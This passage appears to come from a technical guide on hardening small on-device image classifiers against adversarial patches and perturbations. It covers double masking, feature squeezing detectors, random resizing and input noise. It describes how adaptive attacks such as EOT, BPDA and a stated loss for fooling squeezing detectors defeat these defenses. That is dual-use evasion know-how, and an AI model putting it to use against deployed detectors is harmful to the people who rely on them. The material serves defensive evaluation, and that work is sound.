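1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify every result. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
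2. If they disagree, go through the masks whose answers are in the minority. Leave each in place, add every mask in turn as a second one, and classify again. If all the two-mask answers match the one-mask answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes, return the majority answer.

An image has a certificate if the model classifies its clean version correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to a certified image whose correct label is "person", at least one mask completely covers the patch, and the model predicts "person" under that mask. A unanimous first round must therefore also give "person".

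Suppose instead that some masks produce the answer "empty". For each of these masks, the second round also applies M, which hides the patch. The answer then becomes "person", so "empty" fails the test. If "person" is the majority answer, the device returns it in step 3. If "person" is the minority answer, M is among the masks that step 2 checks. M hides the patch wherever the second mask goes, so every answer is "person" and the device returns it.

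The size of the masks depends on how many there are. *PatchCURE* (2023), a successor, gives the rule: to cover every patch of width p while moving in steps of s pixels, a mask needs a width of

m = p + s − 1

The table applies this to the doorbell's threat model, with a 14-pixel patch on a 96 by 96 image. With K masks, the first round takes K passes. An image that triggers every second-round check takes K(K + 1)/2 passes in total, if the device stores and reuses earlier results. The times again assume 36 ms per pass.

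| Masks | Mask width | Image hidden by one mask | Passes if all agree | Most passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 55 pixels | 33% | 4 | 10 | 0.1–0.4 s |
| 3 × 3 | 41 pixels | 18% | 9 | 45 | 0.3–1.6 s |
| 6 × 6 | 27 pixels | 8% | 36 | 666 | 1.3–24 s |

Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask hides more of the image, and a certificate requires the model to give the right answer with two masks in place. Two 41-pixel masks can hide a person some way from the door, so images of small or distant people will often have no certificate. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), PatchCleanser fine-tunes the model with Cutout, which blanks out squares in the training images so that the model learns to handle missing parts.

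An attacker can also exploit the slow path, because any patch that makes the masked answers disagree forces extra passes. These drain the battery and lower the frame rate even if the final answer is right.

Masking suits quantized models unusually well. It needs no random numbers or floating-point arithmetic, and every masked image has the same shape as the original. The proof doesn't depend on a model of the chip's arithmetic, because the developer certifies an image by running the finished integer model file on masked copies of it. Certification with nine masks takes 45 passes per image, or 27 minutes for 1,000 test images on the fastest board.

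*PatchCURE* reduces the computation by masking an intermediate layer instead of the image. The early layers run once, and only the later ones run again for each mask. If the early layers account for 60% of the operations, nine masks take 0.6 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.2 forward passes instead of 9. Each value in the early layers must depend on only a small area of the image. Otherwise a patch would affect the whole layer, and no small mask could remove it. That restriction limits what the early layers can learn, which may lower accuracy.

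*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give an image several labels, such as "person" and "dog". It still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defense for single-label classifiers.

All of these certificates assume a single patch no larger than the chosen size. Two stickers far apart can break the guarantee, because no single mask covers both. A sticker that covers 2% of the picture from two meters away covers 8% from one meter, so the developer has to choose the patch size for the closest distance at which the device still needs to work, and accept larger masks as a result.

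## Feature squeezing as a filter and as a detector

Feature squeezing coarsens an image before the model classifies it, to try to erase an attacker's small changes. Xu, Evans and Qi proposed it in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) because images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room to hide their changes. The model stays the same, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it.

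A device can use feature squeezing as a filter or as a detector. When squeezing is a filter, the model classifies only the squeezed image, which takes one forward pass. When it is a detector, the model classifies the original image and a squeezed copy from each squeezer, and the device raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. This takes one pass for the original and one for each squeezer.

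### Fewer color levels

To reduce a value v between 0 and 1 to b bits, Xu and colleagues compute

v′ = round(v · (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Reducing a pixel value to 3 bits leaves eight levels, numbered 0 to 7 and about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. A value of 130 rounds to level 4 and still does if an attacker raises it by 8, so the rounding removes the change. A value of 125 rounds to level 3, but raising it by 8 moves it to level 4, so the change grows from 8 to about 36.

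Rounding inside a quantized model also erases some changes and enlarges others, but with feature squeezing the attacker can see exactly which values are near a rounding threshold. The table is based on a perturbation budget of 8/255 and gives all 256 possible values equal weight.

| Bits | Distance between levels | Values the attacker can push across a threshold | Size of the change after squeezing |
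|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.2 | 100% | about 8 |
| 4 | 17 | 94% | 17 |
| 3 | 36.4 | 44% | about 36 |
| 1 | 255 | 6% | 255 |

Against an attacker who knows about the rounding, rounding to 5 bits offers essentially no protection at this budget, and rounding to 4 bits roughly doubles the size of the change that reaches the model.

A clever attacker needs far fewer than 8 levels. With 3 bits, about 170 of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image are right next to a threshold, if the values are spread evenly. Suppose crossing the threshold helps the attacker for half of them. Changing those 85 or so values by one level each makes an L2 change of only 0.04 before squeezing, but about 1.3 after.

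### Smoothing

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Xu and colleagues mostly use a 2 by 2 window and take the larger of the two middle values. If an attacker turns one pixel in a gray area white, the window might contain 120, 121, 122 and 255, and the filter returns 122. If the attacker turns two of the four pixels white, the filter returns 255. The filter therefore works best against attacks that change a few scattered pixels by a large amount. Reducing the number of color levels does not undo such changes.

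For each small patch of the image, non-local means searches a larger area for similar patches and replaces the patch with their average. Noise tends to cancel out in the average, while edges stay sharp. A typical setting searches an 11-by-11-pixel area for 3-by-3-pixel patches.

Xu and colleagues tested these squeezers as filters on a large CIFAR-10 network and on a MobileNet trained on ImageNet. They used eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet, with 100 images per attack. None of the attacks was designed to counter the squeezing.

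| Squeezer | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.3% | 69.7% | 2.8% |
| 5-bit color | 94.6% | 20.6% | 69.4% | 30.6% |
| 4-bit color | 93.1% | 44.8% | 68.0% | 52.1% |
| 2 × 2 median | 89.3% | 77.3% | 65.4% | 68.1% |
| Non-local means | 91.2% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 57.1% |

The median filter helped most on average, but it lowered clean accuracy by four to six points. Results varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the filter restored accuracy to 76–88% for the four attacks that change few pixels, but only to 38% for FGSM.

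Xu and colleagues advise against using a single squeezer as the whole defense. In their example, an attacker facing a 1-bit filter sets every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain gray to a person, but the filter turns it into any black and white picture the attacker chooses. A detector would catch this, because the model's outputs for the gray image and the black and white one would be very different.

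### The detector and its threshold

The detector compares the model's class probabilities g(x) for the original image with those for the squeezed image, and adds up the absolute differences:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

The score is 0 if the two outputs are identical and 2 if the model assigns 100% to a different class each time. Suppose the model assigns an original image 70% for cat, 20% for dog and 10% for the rest, and assigns the squeezed image 20%, 70% and 10%. The score is then 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.0. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score.

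Setting the threshold requires only clean images. The developer computes their scores, chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, and sets the threshold so that only that share of the scores exceeds it. With 1,000 clean images and a target of 5%, the 50 highest scores lie above the threshold.

The table gives the best detectors Xu and colleagues found for a target of 5%. "Detected" is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags.

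| Dataset | Squeezers | Passes | Threshold | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, 2 × 2 median | 3 | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 4 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 4 | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds reflect how much squeezing changes the model's predictions on clean images. On MNIST it changes them very little, so even a tiny difference is suspicious. On color images, the threshold has to be so high that the detector would not flag the cat-and-dog example, even though squeezing changed the answer.

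The ImageNet detector raised more false alarms than its target allowed, probably in part because Xu and colleagues set the threshold with only about 450 clean images. A developer should use several thousand, then check the false alarm rate on clean images that weren't used to set the threshold.

A small device can save computation by using a detector with only one squeezer. On CIFAR-10, the 2 by 2 median filter alone detected 83.6% of successful attacks. Adding two more squeezers required two more forward passes and raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, the additional squeezers raised it by about four points.

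These rates are averages over attacks, and the detector did worst on some of the simplest attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught 21% of successful FGSM images and 55% of those from iterated FGSM, which closely resembles PGD. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes than squeezing can undo. A developer who tests with PGD, as most would, can therefore expect a detection rate well below 85%.

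The threshold has to be set on the integer model that will ship. An int-8 softmax layer typically outputs probabilities in steps of 1/256, or about 0.004. That is larger than the MNIST threshold of 0.0029, so any change in the output would raise an alarm.

### Attackers who know about the squeezing

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, distinguish between attackers who know nothing about a detector, those who know its type, and those who know it completely. All the results so far are for attackers who know nothing about the detector.

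*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al., 2017) tests feature squeezing against an attacker with complete knowledge. Like the Carlini and Wagner attack, the attack searches for the smallest L2 change that causes an error, and it is adapted to each form of squeezing. For the median filter, it treats the filter as part of the model and computes gradients through it. For reduced color depth, it runs on the model without the rounding, checks after every step whether the rounded image also fools the model, and restarts many times from random points.

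To beat a detector with both squeezers, they followed the gradients of the original and smoothed versions together. They kept only misclassified images with a detection score below 0.3076, the threshold Xu and colleagues recommended for MNIST at the time.

The attack succeeded on every image in all of these tests. The table gives the average L2 change it needed.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
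| None | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Reduced color depth (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Detector with both squeezers | 4.76 | 0.60 |

The median filter, the best squeezer in the original tests on color images, gave no protection on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a larger 5 by 5 window made the attack easier, with an average change of 0.61.

The detector did force larger changes, but on CIFAR-10 they were still small, typically about three intensity levels per color value. The adversarial images also had a lower average score (0.168) than the clean ones (0.225), so lowering the threshold would have flagged clean images before adversarial ones.

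The figure of 0.95 for reduced color depth is almost certainly too high. An image that gets past the detector nearly always also fools the model after rounding to 3 bits, and the attack found such images with a change of 0.60. The search by He and colleagues relied on luck to get through the rounding, and the earlier arithmetic about values next to a threshold suggests that much smaller changes may be enough.

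Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their final MNIST detector, which has a much lower threshold, and on a better model. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong answer counted as a success, and on 24% to 44% when it had to produce a particular wrong answer. They point out that many of the resulting images look suspicious to a person. When they limited every pixel's change to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less.

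That last test is weak because it clipped the results of an attack run without a limit, instead of searching within the limit from the start. But some of the robustness on MNIST is probably real. Nearly every pixel in these images is close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 can't push a pixel darker than 0.2 across a cutoff of 0.5. A device that reads printed digits on a utility meter might benefit in the same way, but a camera that films people would not.

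Xu and colleagues did not run the attack on their color detectors because they had no version of non-local means that worked with it. The 84.5% and 85.9% detection rates therefore don't measure how well the detectors catch informed attackers. Later evidence gives little reason to expect that they would do well. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues got past bit-depth reduction with BPDA by ignoring the rounding when computing gradients. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite a study in which new loss functions broke all ten detectors it examined.

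Adding more weak detectors doesn't solve the problem either. He et al. combined three unrelated detectors for CIFAR-10 and flagged an image if any of them did. The average change needed to fool the model and all three detectors was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the model alone. This is partly because adversarial examples transfer between detectors. Images made to fool one of the three also fooled another up to 96% of the time.

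A developer who wants to test a squeezing detector today can use a simple adaptive attack. Pick a wrong class t and search within the budget for a change δ that minimizes

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σₖ L(f(sₖ(x + δ)), t)

where sₖ is the k-th squeezer. If the model confidently predicts t for the original and every squeezed version, all the outputs agree and the score is close to zero. BPDA supplies the gradients through the rounding, while a median filter passes the gradient to whichever pixel it selected. With one squeezer, each step takes twice as much computation as ordinary PGD.

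### Squeezing on microcontroller models

Costa and Pinto applied feature squeezing as a filter to their three microcontroller models. They compared it with PixelDefend, which rebuilds each image using a generative network trained on ordinary images, to remove the attacker's changes. The table gives the accuracy of the int-8 models. The attacks in the three rows after the clean one ran on the float model, and the others ran directly on the int-8 model.

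| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, squeezed | CIFAR-10, PixelDefend | Coffee, undefended | Coffee, squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 83.0% | 84.9% | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| AutoAttack | 9.8% | 70.6% | 55.2% | 9.5% | 14.4% |
| C&W-L∞ | 5.6% | 71.4% | 58.6% | 3.3% | 15.2% |
| DeepFool | 78.4% | 81.1% | 83.2% | 40.6% | 63.5% |
| Square-L2 | 67.8% | 73.8% | 71.7% | 65.2% | 68.8% |
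| Square-L∞ | 82.3% | 80.4% | 81.2% | 78.7% | 82.4% |
| Boundary | 6.5% | 82.5% | 74.0% | 1.0% | 75.5% |
| GeoDA | 13.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 50.0% |

On CIFAR-10, squeezing did better than PixelDefend against five of the seven attacks, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower. PixelDefend's generative network also has over 2 million weights, more than Costa and Pinto consider feasible on a microcontroller with a few megabytes of memory. Squeezing is therefore the better choice for small devices.

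None of these attacks took the defense into account, so the results only show how well squeezing works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Costa and Pinto reused the images they had made against the undefended models, arguing that new attacks on a squeezed model would run into gradient masking and give a false sense of security. But that problem calls for adapting the attack to the defense, as He and colleagues had done, rather than omitting it.

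This also makes comparisons with adversarial training misleading. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept only 18.0% accuracy under C&W-L∞, but that attack targeted the hardened model directly.

On the coffee images, squeezing barely helped against AutoAttack and C&W-L∞, even though the attackers were uninformed. Costa and Pinto blame the size of the images, because the attacks change more pixels in a larger image and leave the smoothing filter fewer clean neighbors to work with. However, AutoAttack changed a smaller share of the color values in the coffee images (about 91%) than in the CIFAR-10 images (99%), where squeezing worked well. Under C&W-L∞, the typical change per color value was similar, at 1.6 levels for coffee and 1.2 for CIFAR-10.

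Another possible explanation is that a small window covers a much smaller part of the scene in a large image. A change that varies smoothly over several pixels then looks the same throughout the window, so the median filter doesn't remove it. If so, larger images need larger windows, which would blur the spots that distinguish one coffee disease from another. Costa and Pinto's data aren't enough to tell whether this explanation is correct, so a developer has to test the filter at the product's resolution.

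Accuracy is high under Boundary Attack because the attack searches for images just beyond the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can restore the correct answer. Squeezing undid most of its changes to the coffee images, even though they were about nine times as large as AutoAttack's.

The person detector's clean accuracy rose from 91.0% to 96.6% with squeezing, and its accuracy stayed at or above 93.7% under every attack tested. These results are puzzling because blurring an image normally lowers accuracy slightly, as it did on CIFAR-10. Costa and Pinto don't explain the increase. If both clean figures come from the full test set of 10,961 images, the sampling error is about half a point, which is too small to account for it. The most likely cause is that the two measurements used different images or different versions of the model. Unless someone reproduces the result, it isn't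 a good reason to expect squeezing to improve a person detector.

### Time and memory on the device

Costa and Pinto did not measure the extra computation, but they call it "probably insignificant" when the chip has a digital signal processor (DSP), a unit for fast arithmetic on streams of numbers. Because of the smoothing filter, they consider squeezing practical only on microcontrollers with a DSP or floating-point unit. Reducing the color depth needs neither, since the device can drop the lowest bits of each value or look up the result in a 256-byte table.

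By a rough count, a small median filter probably doesn't need special hardware either. Picking the median value from a 2 by 2 window takes seven comparisons and no fractional arithmetic. A 96 by 96 color image has 27,648 values, so the filter needs about 194,000 comparisons, which take about 2 ms at 100 million simple operations per second. A 3 by 3 window takes around 10 ms with an efficient sorting scheme. Reading the pixels from memory adds to both figures, but the total should still be well below the 36 ms or more that Huckelberry and colleagues measured per query.

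Non-local means needs much more computation. A straightforward version compares 121 patches of nine pixels for every pixel in the image, which comes to about 30 million squared differences per image with three color channels. At the same speed, this would take most of a second. Faster versions exist, but the filter helped so little on CIFAR-10 that a microcontroller product can leave it out.

The additional forward passes account for most of a detector's running time. The estimates below use the time per query on Huckelberry and colleagues' fastest and slowest boards, and exclude the time the filters take.

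| Use | Passes | Fastest board | Slowest board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 36 ms | 245 ms |
| Detector, one squeezer | 2 | 72 ms | 490 ms |
| Detector, three squeezers | 4 | 144 ms | 980 ms |

The detector also has to keep the original image in memory while it prepares the squeezed one, and a 96 by 96 color image takes about 28 KB. The model has to output probabilities as well. If the chip outputs only a label, the detector can still check whether the two labels match, but the developer can't adjust the rate of false alarms.

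### False alarms and what to do about them

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a doorbell that classifies one picture per second would raise 4,320 false alarms a day. If one picture in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 85% of attacks, it raises about 600 false alarms for every attack it catches.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, the detector caught 62% of successful attacks instead of 85%. At that rate, the doorbell would still raise over a thousand false alarms a day.

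The device could wait for several flagged pictures in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01%. But successive pictures from a fixed camera are nearly identical, so if one causes a false alarm, the next one a second later probably will too. The pictures need to be taken far enough apart for the scene to change.

Since most alarms will be false, the response has to take little effort and do no harm. Xu and colleagues suggest alerting the user or switching to a safe mode, such as having a drone return to its base. But then anyone who can show the drone a suitable pattern can send it home. A fallback that the attacker doesn't control and the user doesn't mind is usually better. A phone that unlocks by face recognition can ask for the PIN. A doorbell can take another picture or report a person, as it can when randomized smoothing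 abstains.

The device can also use the model's prediction for the squeezed image, which it has already computed. This helps against attackers who don't know about the detector, since the model classified 77% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly with median filtering alone. An informed attacker would have fooled the model on both the original and squeezed images, so the detector would not have flagged the input.

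Counting alarms may be more useful than reacting to each one. Query attacks produce many failed attempts before they succeed, and Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector flagged 22% of failed adversarial examples. At that rate, 100 failed attempts would trigger about 22 alarms, far more than the 5 or so expected from 100 ordinary images, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The device could respond to such a high count by slowing its answers or temporarily refusing queries.

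This wouldn't stop an attacker who trains a copy of the model, as Huckelberry and colleagues did, because they sent the device only ordinary photographs.

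## Randomizing the input at inference

An attacker can work out in advance what a fixed squeezer will do to every pixel. With input randomization, the device applies a randomly chosen transformation to each input, so even an attacker who has the weights and the code can't predict which one it will use. The defense needs no retraining, and it looked very strong until researchers adapted their attacks to it.

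### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed the best-known version. For an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, it works like this:

1. Draw a whole number r from 299 to 330 and resize the image to r by r pixels.
2. Place the result at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, and fill the rest with zeros.
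3. Run the unchanged network on the frame.

An image of width r fits into the frame at

(331 − r + 1)²

positions. That makes 1,089 positions for r = 299 but only 4 for r = 330. All 32 sizes together give 12,528 patterns.

The computation in a convolutional network grows with the area of its input, so the larger frame takes about 23% more ((331/299)² ≈ 1.23). Xie and colleagues describe the run time as nearly unchanged. A 23% increase would raise the time per query from 36 ms to 44 ms on the fastest of Huckelberry and colleagues' boards and from 245 ms to 300 ms on the slowest.

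Xie and colleagues tested on 5,000 images that all their networks classified correctly. Randomization lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, depending on the network. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3, a large image network, against attackers with different knowledge. The last column covers only 500 of the images.

| Attack | No defense | Attacker unaware of the randomization | Attack on one fixed pattern | Attack on 21 fixed patterns |
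|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 levels | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, 10 levels | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W-L2 | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and C&W-L2 tune a change finely to one network, so the change no longer fits when the image moves by a few pixels. FGSM's cruder changes survive the move much better. When the attacker used 21 patterns, FGSM at 10 levels left 32.8% accuracy, almost the same as for the network with no defense.

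Xie and colleagues also tried placing a 330-pixel image in the 331-pixel frame, which leaves four possible positions. They ran the C&W attack against three positions, and the network still classified 70.2% of the attacked images correctly at the fourth. They took this as evidence that padding works, but a real attacker has no reason to leave out the fourth position.

Xie and colleagues then entered the defense in a competition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, combining it with a network that had gone through ensemble adversarial training. Their entry scored 0.924 against 156 attacks and came second out of 107, while ensemble adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. Every defense faced the same pool of attacked images, so the ranking mostly reflects resistance to transfer attacks. The entry averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns per image, which would take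 1.3 seconds per image on the fastest of the microcontroller boards and 9 seconds on the slowest.

### Expectation over transformation

Xie and colleagues considered it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 patterns at once. But an attacker needs only a good estimate of their average effect. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, searches for a change that raises the loss on average over all the transformations t in the set T that the device draws from. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a few samples are enough to estimate it:

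∇ₓ E_{t∼T}[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

At each step, the attacker draws m new sizes and positions and runs the network on each resulting frame. They pass every gradient back through the padding and resizing to the original pixels, average the gradients, and move the image in that direction. The random error in the average shrinks by a factor of √m, so 30 samples reduce it more than fivefold. Because the patterns are new at every step, the attack can't overfit to a fixed list the way the 21-pattern attack did.

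Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack random resizing and padding on Inception-v3. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 32.8% under the strongest attack in the original tests on that network. They changed each pixel by at most 0.031, or about 8 levels, slightly less than the 10 levels of the original attack. They made the network choose a particular wrong class, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten random draws. EOT also broke random cropping and rescaling, a similar defense.

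*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that breaking Xie and colleagues' defense doesn't require EOT. The earlier adaptive attack used 1,000 steps with 30 samples each, or 30,000 gradients per image, but plain PGD with 200 steps and one random draw per step also succeeded on every image. Each step uses a new pattern, so the attack averages over the patterns as it runs. Fifty steps of plain PGD also broke a defense that rotates the image by up to 90 degrees in either direction.

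EOT helps when the randomness is much stronger. Against noise with σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, a targeted attack succeeded on 34.8% of images with 1,000 steps of one sample each, and on 40.3% with 100 steps of ten samples each. For resizing, padding and weak noise, a developer can start with ordinary PGD if the random transformation is inside the attack loop.

Combining randomness with other weak defenses has not worked either. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) adds randomness to feature squeezing and compares the result with two other randomized defenses. Adaptive attacks defeated all three. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their own attacks that randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason to add it.

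### Randomness against invariance

Adding more randomness to strengthen the defense makes an ordinary network less accurate, so the developer trains the network on transformed images until it gives the same answer whichever transformation the device draws. Making the network invariant to the transformation also helps the attacker, because a change that works under one draw will probably work under the next.

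Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple problem with a single number as input. The two classes have normal distributions centered on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses only the sign of the input. The defense adds a random shift with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The table applies their formulas to σ = 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
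|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| With the random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained for the shift | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The random shift lowers robust accuracy as a share of all inputs from 69.1% to 60.9%. The last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, rises only because the classifier now gets many of the vulnerable inputs wrong without any attack. Retraining recovers some clean accuracy and removes part of this apparent gain. A majority vote over many draws removes the rest, because it gives the same predictions as the undefended classifier.

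The same pattern appeared in tests on real photographs. BaRT, a defense that applies several random transformations in sequence, made attacks harder before the network was fine-tuned on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack then succeeded on nearly every image. Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise also made attacks more successful, though the noise still gave some protection. If a noise defense has a proved radius, its guarantee still holds, because the proof covers every attack within that radius.

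### Small noise against query attacks

A simpler form of randomization adds noise to the input without changing its shape, which takes one line of code. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, use Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, or about 2.5 intensity levels. Randomized smoothing normally uses a σ at least 25 times as large. With this noise, the clean accuracy of the microcontroller-sized ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.3% to 90.6%. Doubling σ lowered it by another three percentage points.

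Noise this weak does little against gradient attacks. It is meant to hinder attackers who can only query the model and have to infer a direction from small differences between its answers. Byun and colleagues found that with σ = 0.01, the score an attacker tries to lower varies between identical queries with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Suppose the attacker estimates a slope as ZOO does, from two queries at a distance h on either side of x, and the true slope is 1. With h = 0.0001, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 280, which hides the slope. With h = 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.6, and averaging a few estimates reveals the slope.

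Adding random noise to the input reduced the average success rate of six attacks on an ImageNet network from 87.9% to 10.0%, with up to 20,000 queries allowed per image. Random resizing and padding reduced it to 22.5%. But these attacks did not account for the randomness.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that earlier work overestimated how well small noise protects a model, because protection depends on the size of the noise relative to the attacker's step, and the attacker can take larger steps. Larger steps also make the attacker's estimate of the model less accurate, which limits how large they can usefully be. For NES, an attack that estimates gradients from random directions, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

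Qin and colleagues tuned the step size for each attack and let it repeat queries to average out the noise. The table gives their results for a large CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Square: success | Square: queries | NES: success | NES: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 98% | 137 | 99% | 466 |
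| Noise, σ = 0.02 | 93.6% | 88% | 762 | 95% | 843 |
| Fine-tuning on noise, none at inference | 91.7% | 94% | 581 | 59% | 999 |
| Fine-tuning on noise, σ = 0.05 at inference | 92.4% | 62% | 1,207 | 48% | 2,806 |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 50% | 1,135 | 19% | 822 |
| Adversarial training, σ = 0.05 at inference | 87.4% | 27% | 1,171 | 16% | 2,499 |

Noise alone made Square Attack use more than five times as many queries, but the attack still succeeded on 88% of images. Its 762 queries would take 27 seconds at 36 ms each. On ImageNet, noise raised the number of queries only from 76.5 to 81.5 and made the attack fail on 10% of images. Noise worked much better against two of the other attacks, which failed on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images, but an attacker can choose the attack that works best.

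Noise has the strongest support as an addition to adversarial training, where it cut the success rate of Square Attack from 50% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. By contrast, much of the gain from fine-tuning on noise came from the fine-tuning itself, at least against NES.

An attacker who sees only the final label can repeat each query and take the most common answer. Byun and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 with σ = 0.01, using HopSkipJump, an attack that follows the decision boundary.

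| Queries per image | Success without repetition | Success with repetition | Repeats of each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | 5 |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% | 10 |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% | 20 |

Byun and colleagues conclude that repetition has limited value because it uses up the attacker's queries. In their results, that holds for 10,000 queries, but repetition clearly helps from 100,000 on. Sending 200,000 queries takes two hours on the fastest board and almost 14 on the slowest, which is manageable for someone who has the device at home.

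Noise protects even less against an attacker who trains a copy of the model. With σ = 0.01, it changed the model's answer for only 2.1% of clean images, so the labels would be almost as useful for training the copy as they are without noise. Byun and colleagues found that noise alone could not stop an attack that combines queries with gradients from substitute networks. Noise combined with adversarial training reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4% at 20,000 queries.

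### Who benefits from another try

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that randomness can make a model more vulnerable to someone who can repeat an attack. Suppose an adversarial image fools a face-recognition lock in 20% of random draws. A lock without randomness might reject the image every time, but ten tries against the randomized one succeed at least once with a probability of

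1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

For a doorbell, the same arithmetic can favor the defender. If a sticker hides a person in 80% of draws and the doorbell takes ten pictures, the person escapes detection in all ten only 11% of the time. This assumes the device draws new randomness for each picture and reports a person after a single detection. A sticker designed with EOT may hide the person in nearly every draw, and then more pictures hardly help.

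### Shapes, random numbers and testing

Padding keeps the frame size constant, so the developer can compile the model once, for the larger frame. The network doesn't need retraining if it averages over all positions before its last layer, as many modern networks do. If the last layer has separate weights for each position, those weights no longer match the larger input. Activations for the larger frame take up to 23% more working memory, which a microcontroller may not have. In an int8 model, the border has to be filled with the zero point, since the integer 0 may represent a value other than zero.

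Small images allow few random patterns. With the same proportions, a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image would get a 35-pixel frame and 29 patterns, few enough for an attacker to target all at once. A 96-pixel image would get a 106-pixel frame and 505 patterns. The developer could instead keep the frame at the original image size and shrink the image within it, which avoids the extra computation but loses detail.

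Noise can also be too small for the number format. Byun and colleagues also tested σ = 0.001, about a quarter of an intensity level. If the model accepts only whole levels as input, rounding would remove this noise from about 95% of the color values. Noise with σ = 0.01 is large enough to remain after rounding.

The device also needs a good source of random numbers. If its generator starts from the same seed at every power-on, an attacker who has read out the firmware can restart the device and predict every draw. Choosing a resizing pattern takes only about 14 random bits, but adding noise to a 96 by 96 color image takes 27,648 random values. If the chip has a hardware random number generator, it can supply the seed for a cryptographic generator, which can then produce these values. This keeps an attacker from predicting the draws, but it doesn't stop EOT, which works without knowing them.

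Randomness makes testing harder because the same image can pass in one run and fail in the next. A test build should accept a fixed seed and record it so that developers can reproduce a failure. The shipped build should not accept a fixed seed.

The result also depends on how the tester counts successes. Suppose an attacked image fools the model in half of all draws. Over ten draws, the image almost always counts as robust if the attack must succeed every time, and as broken if one success is enough. *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends attacking the average of the model's outputs over all random draws, which is a deterministic classifier, and using enough samples to estimate it accurately. Researchers typically use 10 to 30. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* also advises testing a version of the defense without randomness. If that version is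 equally robust, the device doesn't need the random numbers.

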